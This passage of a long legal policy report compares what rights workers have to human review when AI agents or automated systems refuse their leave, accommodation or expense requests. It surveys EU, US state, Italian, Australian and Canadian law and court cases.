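| Explanation | On request, normally within a month | Without undue delay, with written reasons for serious decisions | On request, with no fixed deadline |
| Individual review | By a person, where the employer relies on contract or consent | On request, with a reply within two weeks | None |

A courier can therefore have clearer rights over a refused shift than the payroll clerk has over hours that affect her health. The directive's recitals justify special treatment partly on the ground that platform workers might have no direct contact with a human manager. That distinction was sensible when ordinary employees took their requests to a team leader, but it is less convincing once their employer has an agent handle those requests.

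The call-centre worker's employer comes close to the definition of a platform if software routes customers' online requests to individual staff. It would probably still fall outside the definition, because the recitals distinguish platforms from more traditional ways of organising services. National governments can extend platform workers' protection to other employees, but Germany doesn't currently plan to, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

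### Whether every worker should have these rights

In a resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament called on the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would also cover workers outside platforms. The law would require human oversight and leave the most serious decisions, such as dismissals, to people. The Commission replied by letter on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026).

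The European Commission then took up the subject while preparing a Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026, it asked unions and employers about five areas, including algorithmic management and AI at work (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the consultation ran until 28 September, and the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, said it remained to be seen whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five areas. At the end of November, the Commission still hadn't adopted a proposal, although the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped for one in early December.

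The European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2026), called for EU legislation on algorithmic management in its reply to the first consultation. In July it welcomed the second consultation but found the proposals too weak, and argued that the Commission's non-legislative options would not bring the change workers urgently need.

The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unfair schedules or unreasonable targets. They want enforceable rights to independent human review in every sector, whatever the technology, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. The employer would remain responsible for software it bought. They also cite a survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management, though this figure doesn't show how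 many of those companies let the technology refuse requests.

BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, opposes further legislation. Employers argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing rules on consulting staff already cover the subject, and that companies should have time to apply those laws before the EU adds to them. They also say more paperwork would burden small firms most. The timing argument has some force, since the AI Act's high-risk duties won't start for another year and nobody yet knows how well they will work.

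The claim that existing law is enough is much weaker for routine decisions. Waiting until December 2027 won't give the call-centre worker a right to review, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains one for a refusal as small as hers. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. But the experiment covered few firms and involved consulting staff about a system rather than reviewing individual refusals, so it provides little evidence of what a right of review would cost.

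If the Commission proposes such a right, Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive is the obvious model. Copying it unchanged would help the clerk and the sales engineer more than the call-centre worker. For leave requests, the deadline for a reply would have to depend on the dates requested, so that someone answered her before Thursday.

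## What review rights do workers in the United States have?

No federal law in the United States gives workers a general right to have a person review a decision that software made. Most private employment is at will, so either side can end it at any time, for any reason the law doesn't forbid. If an employer can dismiss the call-centre worker without a reason, it can also refuse her two days off without one. She can demand more only if a statute, her contract or a union agreement provides it. Some public employees also have a constitutional right to due process, and many union members can take a refusal to arbitration. Staff handbooks often don't help, because many state that they are not contracts.

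At-will employment also makes complaining risky, because the employer can usually dismiss someone for arguing about a refusal. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. If the call-centre worker and two colleagues write to the manager about the unreliable team calendar, the Act protects all three, but it may not protect her if she complains alone about her own refused request.

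### Where a request carries a legal entitlement

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for a worker's disability unless this would cause undue hardship. The Act lists modified work schedules as an example of an accommodation. Civil rights lawyer Inimai Chettiar, quoted in Roll Call's *Lawyers say new CDC policy may violate federal disability law* (2025), said the law defines accommodation widely and undue hardship narrowly, so it more often favours the employee. The duty also extends beyond job tasks. The Department of Energy's *Reasonable Accommodation Policy* (2026) covers equal access to the "benefits and privileges of employment", which could help a blind worker who can't book leave through a chat window.

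Under the ADA regulations, an employer may need to start an "informal, interactive process" with a worker to find a reasonable accommodation. The worker explains what she needs and why, without having to use legal terms. If the disability isn't obvious, the employer may ask for medical evidence. After discussing the options with her, the employer may choose a different accommodation from the one she asked for, as long as it is effective. Most federal courts don't treat skipping this conversation as a violation in itself, so the worker must also show that a reasonable accommodation was available. California's disability law, which covers employers with five or more employees, makes failing to hold a timely, good-faith conversation a separate violation.

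Neither law expressly requires a person to conduct the conversation. An agent could ask the payroll clerk which hours are hardest for her, request the medical report and suggest alternatives on the day she applied, while an HR department might take weeks. But the clerk's agent only looked for a document and refused her request when it found none, without discussing it with her. The ADA also requires employers to keep medical information in separate confidential files. A report missing from the personnel file may therefore be in the medical file, and the employer can't reasonably treat its absence as proof that she never sent one.

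An agent that can only compare requests with a list of approved adjustments can't agree to anything that isn't on the list, so someone else has to take over before it refuses a request. The employer remains liable whether the agent or a person handles the request.

The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) gives eligible workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year, for reasons such as their own serious illness or a parent's. It covers private employers with at least 50 employees. Helping a sister move house doesn't qualify, but the clerk could probably take the first two hours of each day as medical leave if her doctor certified the need. If she works 40 hours a week, 12 weeks of leave is 480 hours, which would last 48 weeks at ten hours a week. She would lose the pay for those hours, so starting and finishing later would be much better for her.

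The FMLA regulations set unusually specific procedures. The employer must normally tell the worker within five business days whether she is eligible for leave. If her medical certificate is incomplete, the employer must tell her in writing what is missing and give her at least seven days to supply it. An AI agent could send these notices, and would probably miss fewer deadlines than a busy HR office. But having the agent phone the doctor to clarify the certificate would risk breaking the regulations, which reserve that call for a health care provider, an HR professional, a leave administrator or a manager other than the worker's direct supervisor.

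A worker doesn't have to mention the FMLA when asking for leave. If she types "my mother is having heart surgery on Thursday", the agent has to recognise that the Act may apply. If it treats the message as an ordinary holiday request and refuses it because three colleagues are away, the employer may be in breach, since short staffing is not a ground for refusing FMLA leave.

Federal law protects expense reimbursement the least. It generally requires employers to repay expenses only when the cost would push the worker's pay below the legal minimum, and one hotel bill is unlikely to do that to a sales engineer's pay.

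### The Labor Department's plan for its own staff

The US Department of Labor enforces the FMLA in private companies, but it has struggled to answer its own employees' accommodation requests. Government Executive's *Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees* described a backlog of hundreds of cases and said some employees had waited a year or longer. A union official said almost a thousand employees still had no accommodation. Requests rose after the Trump administration ordered staff back to the office, while the department's HR workforce shrank.

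A 2026 internal email set out a plan to use AI on the backlog, with four applications under review. The software could sort requests by complexity and by how well the documents support them, flag incomplete or inconsistent medical evidence, and prompt employees for missing information. It could also assess whether the requested accommodation would work and suggest equally effective alternatives. Staff at the department's Civil Rights Center would still make the decisions.

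Jodi Hershey, a former accommodation specialist at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, agreed that the delays were a problem but doubted that this safeguard was enough. If software has already sorted the case and suggested an answer, she said, the human is "grading the algorithm's homework". She wants reviewers to be able to reach a different conclusion, and employees to know that software was involved. She also fears that requests with thin documentation will go to the back of the queue, even though the people who make them often have the worst access to health care.

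The email presents as a problem that staff must "engage substantively with every request regardless of completeness or likely outcome", but the interactive process requires something close to that. The email doesn't propose making weak requests wait longer, and the effect of sorting would depend on what happens to incomplete requests. The clerk would benefit if the software asked for her report on the first day, but not if it ranked her request below every complete one and left it there for months.

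Michael Fallings, a lawyer quoted in the same article, warned about the privacy risks of putting medical records through AI tools. The department has already had trouble protecting these records, with a leak affecting people who had requested accommodations since October 2023 (Heckman, 2026, *Nearly 3,150 Labor employees seeking disability accommodations impacted by data leak*). In September, House lawmakers criticised the department's accommodation delays and found that it rarely considered temporary accommodations (Heckman, 2026, *Labor’s disability accommodation delays under scrutiny by House lawmakers*). The department then decided to review existing accommodations every year and perhaps ask for new medical evidence (Heckman, 2026, *Disability accommodations at Labor get extra scrutiny with annual reviews*). The annual reviews will give the same staff more cases to process.

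### What California's SB 947 requires

California's SB 947 deals specifically with software that makes decisions at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text and earlier drafts. The law covers public and private employers of any size. It defines an automated decision system as a process derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics whose output assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. An AI agent that refuses leave easily fits this definition, but scheduling software with sliders may not if an administrator set every condition by hand.

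Its rules on human review apply only to discipline and dismissal. If the clerk's stiff joints mean she keeps arriving at ten despite the refusal, and attendance software recommends a written warning, her employer can't rely solely on that recommendation. An employer that relies on it "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the software's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

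This review may not help her much. The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. The clock records will confirm that she arrived at ten, but they won't show that she had asked for a later start or that her report was still with occupational health. The law lets reviewers consult personnel files, interview witnesses and use other evidence, but it doesn't require them to.

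When the employer tells her about the warning, it must also give her a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, and that retaliation is illegal. It must also name a human contact. She may ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers will be tempted to describe the software as one factor among several. But in a case about human review, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

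The clerk can't bring that case herself, because only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and in court they may also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. A union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement does so explicitly, sets wages and working conditions, and itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

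One provision, section 1522(a), does extend to schedules, leave and pay. An employer may not use an automated system to violate any labour, safety, employment or civil rights law, to infer a worker's protected status, such as a disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it. So if the agent's refusal breaches disability law, the employer also breaches SB 947. This adds a penalty and another agency that can investigate, but no new entitlement, so it doesn't help the call-centre worker unless another law gave her those two days.

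The ban on inferring protected status could also conflict with the need to recognize requests for disability accommodation. An agent has to notice that "my hands don't work before ten" may be such a request, but noticing this comes close to inferring a disability. A court would probably not punish an employer whose agent passed the message to HR. Software that guesses who is ill from patterns of absence is a much clearer violation.

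### How the right to appeal disappeared

An earlier California bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, would have helped workers contest routine decisions. Under a 2025 draft of the bill, SB 7 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", as described by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a worker had 30 days to appeal an "employment-related decision" informed by an automated system. The employer had to respond within 14 days and appoint a reviewer who could consider all the evidence and overturn the decision. Workers could also correct errors in the data.

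California's legislature removed the appeal from *SB 7* (2025) before passing the bill. The final version still required employers to give workers written notice 30 days before first using a system for employment-related decisions, which it defined to include decisions that materially affect benefits, hours and schedules. With that notice, the call-centre worker would at least have known that software might be involved in her refusal.

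California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In a statement quoted by HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes “No Robo Bosses Act”* (2025) gives basic scheduling software as an example of such a tool. State senator Steven Choi's *Veto Request* (2025) makes a similar complaint about low-risk uses. The objection is reasonable, because people stop reading notices that arrive for every minor program. But basic scheduling software also refuses leave, so it isn't always innocuous.

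McNerney returned with SB 947 in February 2026, without the advance notice, and the bill became weaker as it went through the legislature.

| | SB 7, as vetoed | SB 947, as introduced | SB 947, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to workers | 30 days before first use | None | None |
| Human review of discipline and dismissal | If the employer relied primarily on software | If software assisted the decision | If the employer relied primarily on software |
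| What the reviewer must do | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently | Corroborate, if necessary from the same data |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Lawsuits by workers | No | Yes | No |

The first draft of SB 947 also restricted the use of individual workers' data to set pay, and banned employers from relying mainly on customer ratings for decisions on matters such as hours and schedules. The Assembly removed both provisions. None of the three versions in the table gave workers a right to appeal a refused request.

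### California's privacy rules from January 2027

Newsom also argued that privacy regulations then in preparation already covered part of the subject, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). From 1 January 2027, those regulations, under the California Consumer Privacy Act, bind employers that use automated decision technology. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that the business decides without human involvement (Faegre Drinker, 2025). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer whose manager confirms fifty refusals in ten minutes would find this test as hard to meet as the European one.

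An earlier draft of California's rules included a broader right to opt out. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the California Privacy Protection Agency was turning a privacy law into general AI regulation, and wanted the opt-out limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency confirmed in its response to comments that the final rules have that limit.

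The decision must also be "significant". Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* lists seven kinds of employment decision that qualify: hiring, allocation of work, compensation, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. An agent that assigns shifts is clearly covered. The call-centre worker could argue that refusing her leave allocates work to her on Thursday and Friday, or that paid leave is part of her compensation, since the regulation mentions benefits alongside salary and bonuses. The clerk could make similar arguments about her hours. The sales engineer has a weaker argument, because repaying his hotel bill returns his own money rather than rewarding his work. Nobody has tested these readings in court.

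If the rules apply, the employer must notify workers before using the technology and let them opt out of it. An opt-out is a stronger protection than an appeal because a person makes the original decision. But an article in the National Law Review explains that the employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets workers appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must also consider what the worker submits, which would include the engineer's chat message if his claim were covered.

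The same article describes an exception that matters more for routine decisions. An employer that uses the technology solely to allocate work or set compensation need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. So even if the call-centre worker persuaded a regulator that the refusal she received was a significant decision about the allocation of work, she could still have no right to a human reviewer.

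She would still have the right to information, including the purpose of the technology, how it processed her data, and what role its output played in the decision, according to another National Law Review article. The employer normally has 45 days to reply, so she would get her answer weeks after the house move. Many workers won't have even this right, because the regulations exempt non-profit organisations and most small businesses. Littler puts the revenue threshold at $26.6 million a year, though a smaller company can be covered if it handles large amounts of personal data.

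### Colorado's reduced law and Seattle's rule on deactivation

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new act, signed on 14 May 2026, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it. LawFuel reported in June that a court order had suspended enforcement of both acts. xAI would not request an injunction until the state had finished writing its rules, and the suspension would last until 14 days after the court ruled on that request.

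On paper, the Colorado act comes closer than SB 947 to a general right of review. It applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision, so it can still cover decisions that a manager gives final approval. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, people who get an adverse outcome must receive a plain-language description of the software's role within 30 days. They can then correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Ogletree Deakins notes that the act protects current employees as well as applicants in decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and similar matters.

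However, the act excludes low-stakes or routine decisions, CFO Dive reports. That probably rules out the decisions about two days' leave and the hotel bill. The clerk could argue that a decision affecting her health and her ability to keep her job is neither low-stakes nor routine. Even then, Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* notes that employers must offer human review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review, so the act would not cover an agent that only passes the clerk's request to HR. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to Argento, Gordon and Wang's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*. Employers must keep relevant records for at least three years.

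Seattle has a more detailed procedure for a narrower group, people who deliver food or do other work through apps. Its ordinance on deactivation took effect in January 2025. A platform must give its reasons for closing an account and the records behind them, and must generally give 14 days' notice except in cases of serious misconduct. The worker can challenge the decision and must get an answer within 14 days. Uber and Instacart argued that the ordinance violated their freedom of speech, but a federal appeals court refused to block it in 2025. A courier in Seattle can see the evidence and dispute it before losing the account, unlike the drivers in the Amsterdam cases. The ordinance covers only deactivation, so it doesn't help a courier when an AI agent refuses an expense claim.

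### What unions and employers argue

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, argues that software should not make decisions that affect people's livelihoods without human oversight. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said "Bosses should have souls" in support of the earlier bill (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The federation cites a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that helps people write CVs, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. The survey covered decisions such as raises and dismissals, so it is weak evidence about how often software refuses leave. A legislative analysis mentions a California software developer who lost three weeks' pay after a faulty record led a system to lock him out of his office and computer.

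A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce replied that SB 947 would raise costs, expose "even the smallest of employers" to expensive lawsuits, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. The lawsuit objection was serious for the first draft but is much less convincing for the final law, which workers can't enforce in court. Local governments objected more specifically that union agreements already let many of their employees appeal, and that a separate set of rights could cause confusion. The law's waiver partly addresses this concern, but only where the union agrees to it.

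Employers may have less to fear from the law than they claim, because enforcing it is expensive. The Labor Commissioner's office expected up to 4,000 complaints a year under a broader version of the bill, and estimated that 285 extra investigations would cost about $5.1 million. Each investigation would therefore cost nearly $18,000, while the penalty is $500 per violation. The commissioner will probably concentrate on employers that break the law repeatedly. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) still advises employers to build in human review and keep records of it.

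### The three requests in California and elsewhere

The clerk has a strong claim in every state if her employer has at least 15 employees. Her best first step is to reply that occupational health has the report. The employer then knows how to check, and if it ignores her, that would be good evidence that it never took part in the interactive process. The ADA also forbids retaliation for asking. If the employer still refuses, she normally has to file a complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before she can sue, which can take months. In California she can also sue over the failure to discuss her request. California's civil rights regulations have applied anti-discrimination rules to automated systems since October 2025. They also require employers to keep the data from those systems for four years, so a record of what the agent did should still exist.

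The sales engineer's rights depend most on his state. California's Labor Code entitles him to his necessary work expenses, with interest, and he can't waive this right. The test is whether he reasonably had to spend €190 during the trade fair, so the €150 limit in the travel policy doesn't settle the claim. He can take it to the Labor Commissioner, and the law protects him from retaliation for doing so. In a state without such a statute, he can argue that the policy and his manager's approval amounted to a binding promise. At-will employment doesn't let an employer break a promise to repay money he has already spent. He could go to a small claims court, but few people would sue their employer over one hotel bill, especially if the employer could legally dismiss them for suing.

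The call-centre worker can't make her employer reconsider, whether she works in California or in a state without its rules. California treats accrued holiday as wages, so she keeps the two days or their value, but her employer still decides when she takes them. From January 2027 she may also be able to find out how the agent used her data, if her employer is large enough and the refusal counts as a significant decision. In a state without these rules, she depends on the company's own procedure. If it has none, she can only tell her team leader about the cancelled leave and ask for the calendar to be corrected before Thursday.

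## What must a public employer do when software decides?

Suppose the facts of the call-centre worker's case are the same, except that the employer is a city council instead of a company. The council gets its powers from statute and must use them in line with administrative law, the rules on how public authorities make decisions. An authority generally has to hear the people affected, have the right official decide and keep an open mind where the law gives it a choice. Often it must also give reasons. These duties apply without a threshold like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, although they demand more as the stakes rise. They also still apply under Britain's looser data protection rules. *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report on human review in London's councils, points out that all automated decisions must still comply with administrative and equality law.

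Public employees can't always use these rules against their own employer. In Germany and France, public law sets civil servants' terms of employment, but English judges usually treat a dispute over a council worker's leave as a matter of contract. Canada's Supreme Court held in Dunsmuir (2008) that a public employee with a contract generally can't rely on public law to demand a hearing before dismissal. The employer's duties are strongest when the power it is using comes from a statute or regulation, not just a contract.

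### How an agent can break the rules

Italian law has required reasons for nearly all administrative decisions since 1990. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but judges often require them when a decision is serious or looks odd. An agent that refuses a request by citing only "operational requirements" gives almost no reasons. If an official signs the agent's explanation, they are giving reasons for a decision they never made, and the explanation may not match what produced the refusal.

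A fair hearing doesn't have to take place in person before a panel. For two days' leave, it might be enough to let the employee reply to a message before the decision is made. An agent that declines the request within seconds gives the payroll clerk no chance to say that occupational health has her medical report.

Administrative law also restricts who may decide. If a regulation empowers the head of a department to grant leave, that person can usually authorise other officials to do it. English courts have accepted since 1943 that civil servants may decide in a minister's name, partly because they answer to the minister. Software can't be held accountable in that way, so a department would be safer with a statute that expressly allows software to decide. Having an official adopt the agent's list without reading it doesn't solve the problem, because the official hasn't made the decision.

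The last duty is not to apply a policy rigidly where the law gives discretion. In *Directive*, a study of internal government rules in Canada, Mabkhout (2026) explains that courts step in when an authority applies such a rule automatically, without regard to the facts of the case. English judges likewise let authorities have policies, provided they will listen to anyone with something new to say. If the leave rules let managers make exceptions, an employer breaches this duty when its agent refuses every request that would leave fewer than eight people at work.

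A public employer can let the agent grant requests that meet the policy and send all the others to someone with the power to make exceptions. That person can then weigh the worker's reasons. If the agent weighed them, it would exercise a discretion that the law gave to an official, which may break the rule about who decides.

### Secret scores in Houston

The best-known American case about a public employer's software concerned dismissals. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state can't take away a person's property without due process of law. A public job counts as property if the employee has a legal claim to keep it, for instance because the employer can end the contract only for good cause.

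From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program owned by the software company SAS. It compared the progress of each teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands. A teacher who scored −2.01 fell into a lower band than one who scored −1.99, although the difference means nothing. The district aimed to keep at most 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

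Education Week (2017) reported that the Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not verify the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them, even with far more access than a teacher would get. To correct one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's score, so it didn't promptly correct mistakes it found.

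The judge relied on a 1982 appeal ruling about two air traffic controllers whose employer dismissed them over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. The appeal court held that a description of the laboratory's methods wasn't enough, because the controllers needed a chance to test the result themselves. By the same reasoning, Houston's teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The district argued that due process couldn't force SAS to give up its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that the remedy was to stop basing such decisions on secret scores.

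The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The judge refused to dismiss the procedural claim before trial, but he did not decide how much disclosure would have satisfied due process. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores were irrational. On that argument, he said the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

The parties settled in October 2017, so no trial or appeal tested the reasoning. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

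Routine refusals will seldom get this protection. The Texas court mentioned a Tennessee case in which teachers had no property interest in performance bonuses, and a worker's claim to a particular Thursday off is probably even weaker. The sales engineer would have a stronger claim if he worked for a state university whose regulations promise to repay approved expenses, but with only €190 at stake, a form for disputing the refusal might be all the process he is due.

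Houston matters more when a routine refusal leads to a serious consequence such as dismissal. If a public employer dismissed the clerk for repeatedly arriving at ten, and her contract required good cause for dismissal, she could argue that a fair hearing had to cover the agent's refusal to let her start later. She would need to know which files the agent had searched.

### The Italian teachers

Italy's 2015 school reform led to a large national round of hiring and transfers, in which software matched teachers with posts. The software assigned some teachers to provinces far from home, or to a type of school they hadn't preferred, while lower-ranked colleagues got better posts. The ministry couldn't give them an intelligible explanation.

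The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers in April 2019. It treated the algorithm as a legal rule written in mathematical form. The administration therefore had to be able to explain in ordinary language who wrote it, which data it used, how it ranked competing priorities and how it worked overall. The court held that the procedure was unlawful if no one could understand how the software had assigned the posts, so the teachers didn't have to find the error first.

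In three more judgments that December, the Council of State corrected a lower court that had been hostile to replacing officials with software. It accepted that automation could make administration faster and more consistent, even where officials have some discretion, and it set out three principles. People must be able to learn that an automated decision exists and understand its logic (knowability). A human must be able to check the decision and confirm or reject it. The administration must also guard against discrimination, including by correcting inaccurate data. The court was less protective of trade secrets than the Texas judge. In its view, a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that this role requires.

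The Council of State applied the same principles in February 2020, and Italy wrote versions of them into its 2023 public procurement code. A 2025 law on AI goes further on human control. It lets public bodies use AI in administrative decisions only to support the person who decides, and that person remains solely responsible.

These principles have limits for the requests discussed here. The 2019 rulings require a human who "can" confirm or reject a decision, so a public employer could argue that review on request is enough. Since the 1990s, Italian law has also treated most decisions about individual public employees as those of an ordinary employer, and sent disputes about them to the labour courts. Those courts have heard cases about later software that assigns supply teachers. If no post on a teacher's list was free in the first round, the software treated the teacher as having withdrawn,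 and offered posts that became free afterwards to people lower in the ranking. Several judges sided with the teachers, reasoning that nobody can turn down a post that isn't yet available.

### Is a computer-generated letter a decision?

Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation, decided by the Full Federal Court of Australia in 2018, concerned a computer-generated letter. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 he received a letter from the tax office that set a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including the interest. He borrowed money and paid the lump sum on time. The tax office then told him that he still owed most of the interest. An official had entered information into a computer, which produced the letter from a template, and the official had not read it before it was sent.

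Two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly, and that the letter was only the expression. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that automated systems were making it outdated to assume that a person always thinks before an authority acts, and that an authority shouldn't be able to disown a letter that any reader would take for a decision. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

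The majority's view could hurt a worker whose leave request an agent approves, because her department could tell her, after she has booked a flight, that nobody decided to give her the leave. It could also help a worker whose request an agent refuses. If nobody has decided, her request is still open and she can insist that an official deal with it. The case may not apply to such agents, though, because it concerned a letter that didn't match what the official had meant to do, not a system that an authority had deliberately set up to decide.

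Many Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own. The Public Service Act also gives most federal public servants, those below the senior ranks, a simpler route. They can seek review of actions that affect their employment, usually from their agency first and then from the Merit Protection Commissioner. These actions include a failure to act, which an agency would be admitting to if it said that nobody had made the decision.

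The Robodebt scheme unlawfully used automated income averaging to claim debts from welfare recipients. In 2023, the royal commission on the scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with clear routes to review. The government accepted the idea and began consulting on it in November 2024.

From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make, if those decisions could significantly affect people. This will give workers general notice but no explanation of an individual refusal. The change will also help company staff less than federal employees, because the Act largely exempts private employers' handling of employee records.

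### Canada's scale of impact

Canada has the most detailed public-sector rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. Since 2023 it has covered internal services such as hiring and performance management, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive protects federal employees as well as the public. The directive applies even when software supplies only a recommendation, a score or a summary and an officer makes the final decision.

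The directive also covers simple rule engines, which the EU's AI Act leaves out. The guide excludes software that only does calculations or applies clear criteria from legislation. But a minimum of eight people at work is normally a manager's judgement, not a statutory rule, so a leave system that enforces it should be covered. The directive's exclusion for checking whether a form is complete should not apply to the clerk's case, because it is for software that moves a complete form to the next step, and her agent refused the request.

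Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The 2023 version of the directive attached these duties to them:

| | Level I | Level II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | In plain language | In plain language, with published details of the system |
| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one if the system helps refuse a benefit or service | As at level II |
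| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision |
| Recourse | Any existing way to challenge the decision | As at level I | As at level I |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A 2024 draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, extended notice to level I and called for recourse that is "timely, effective, and easy to access". The scale remains, and *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from the software consultancy Button, notes that human intervention is still mandatory only from level III. It adds that older systems had to comply by 24 June 2026.

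A system for ordinary leave would probably land at level I or II, since one refusal has a small and brief effect. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns up to 169 points for risk, and level I ends at 25% of them. Suppose a leave agent scores 48 points, or 28%, which puts it at level II. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The agent's score then falls to 40.8 points, or 24%, which puts it at level I. Under the 2023 duties, the call-centre worker would then lose her individual explanation because her employer scored well on safeguards.

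The level applies to the whole system rather than to each request. An agent that handles disability adjustments as well as leave would score higher, because the tool counts sensitive data and effects on health and on people with disabilities. If that raised it to level III, a person would have to make the final decision even on a single day's leave. Departments therefore have a reason to split the two tasks between separate systems. They also score their own systems, and Button lists the lack of independent checks among the directive's weaknesses.

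A worker can't simply sue over a missing notice. As Mabkhout explains, directives of this kind bind officials internally and normally give outsiders no rights. A court can examine such a directive only indirectly, when somebody challenges a particular decision, for example as unfair. The directive tells departments to point people to the channels they already have, which for most federal employees means a grievance, rather than creating a new appeal. It doesn't cover some large employers, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

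### How much of this can private employers take on?

Private employers aren't bound by administrative law or, in the United States, by constitutional due process, so a private school in Houston could have used the same secret scores. The usual justification is that the state has powers no company has, and that people can leave a bad employer more easily than a government. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it is weaker for routine decisions, such as when a worker who is refused a day off would have to find a new job to get it.

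Courts have already extended some of a public authority's duties to private employers. In Braganza v BP Shipping (2015), BP had refused a death benefit to the widow of an engineer who disappeared from a ship, because it concluded that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court held that an employer with the power to make such a decision under a contract must consider what is relevant and ignore what isn't, much as a public authority must. If a contract leaves holiday dates to the manager's discretion, the call-centre worker could argue that her employer breaches it by using an agent that never looks at her reasons, though she would be unlikely to recover enough to make suing worthwhile.

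Quebec has done more by statute. Since September 2023, a business there that uses personal information to make a decision exclusively by automated means must tell the person so by the time it announces the decision. On request, it must give the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put their case to a member of staff who can review it. The law applies however minor the decision, so it would cover a decision about two days' leave. But like Article 22, it covers only fully automated decisions, and it sets no deadline that would ensure the worker an answer before Thursday.

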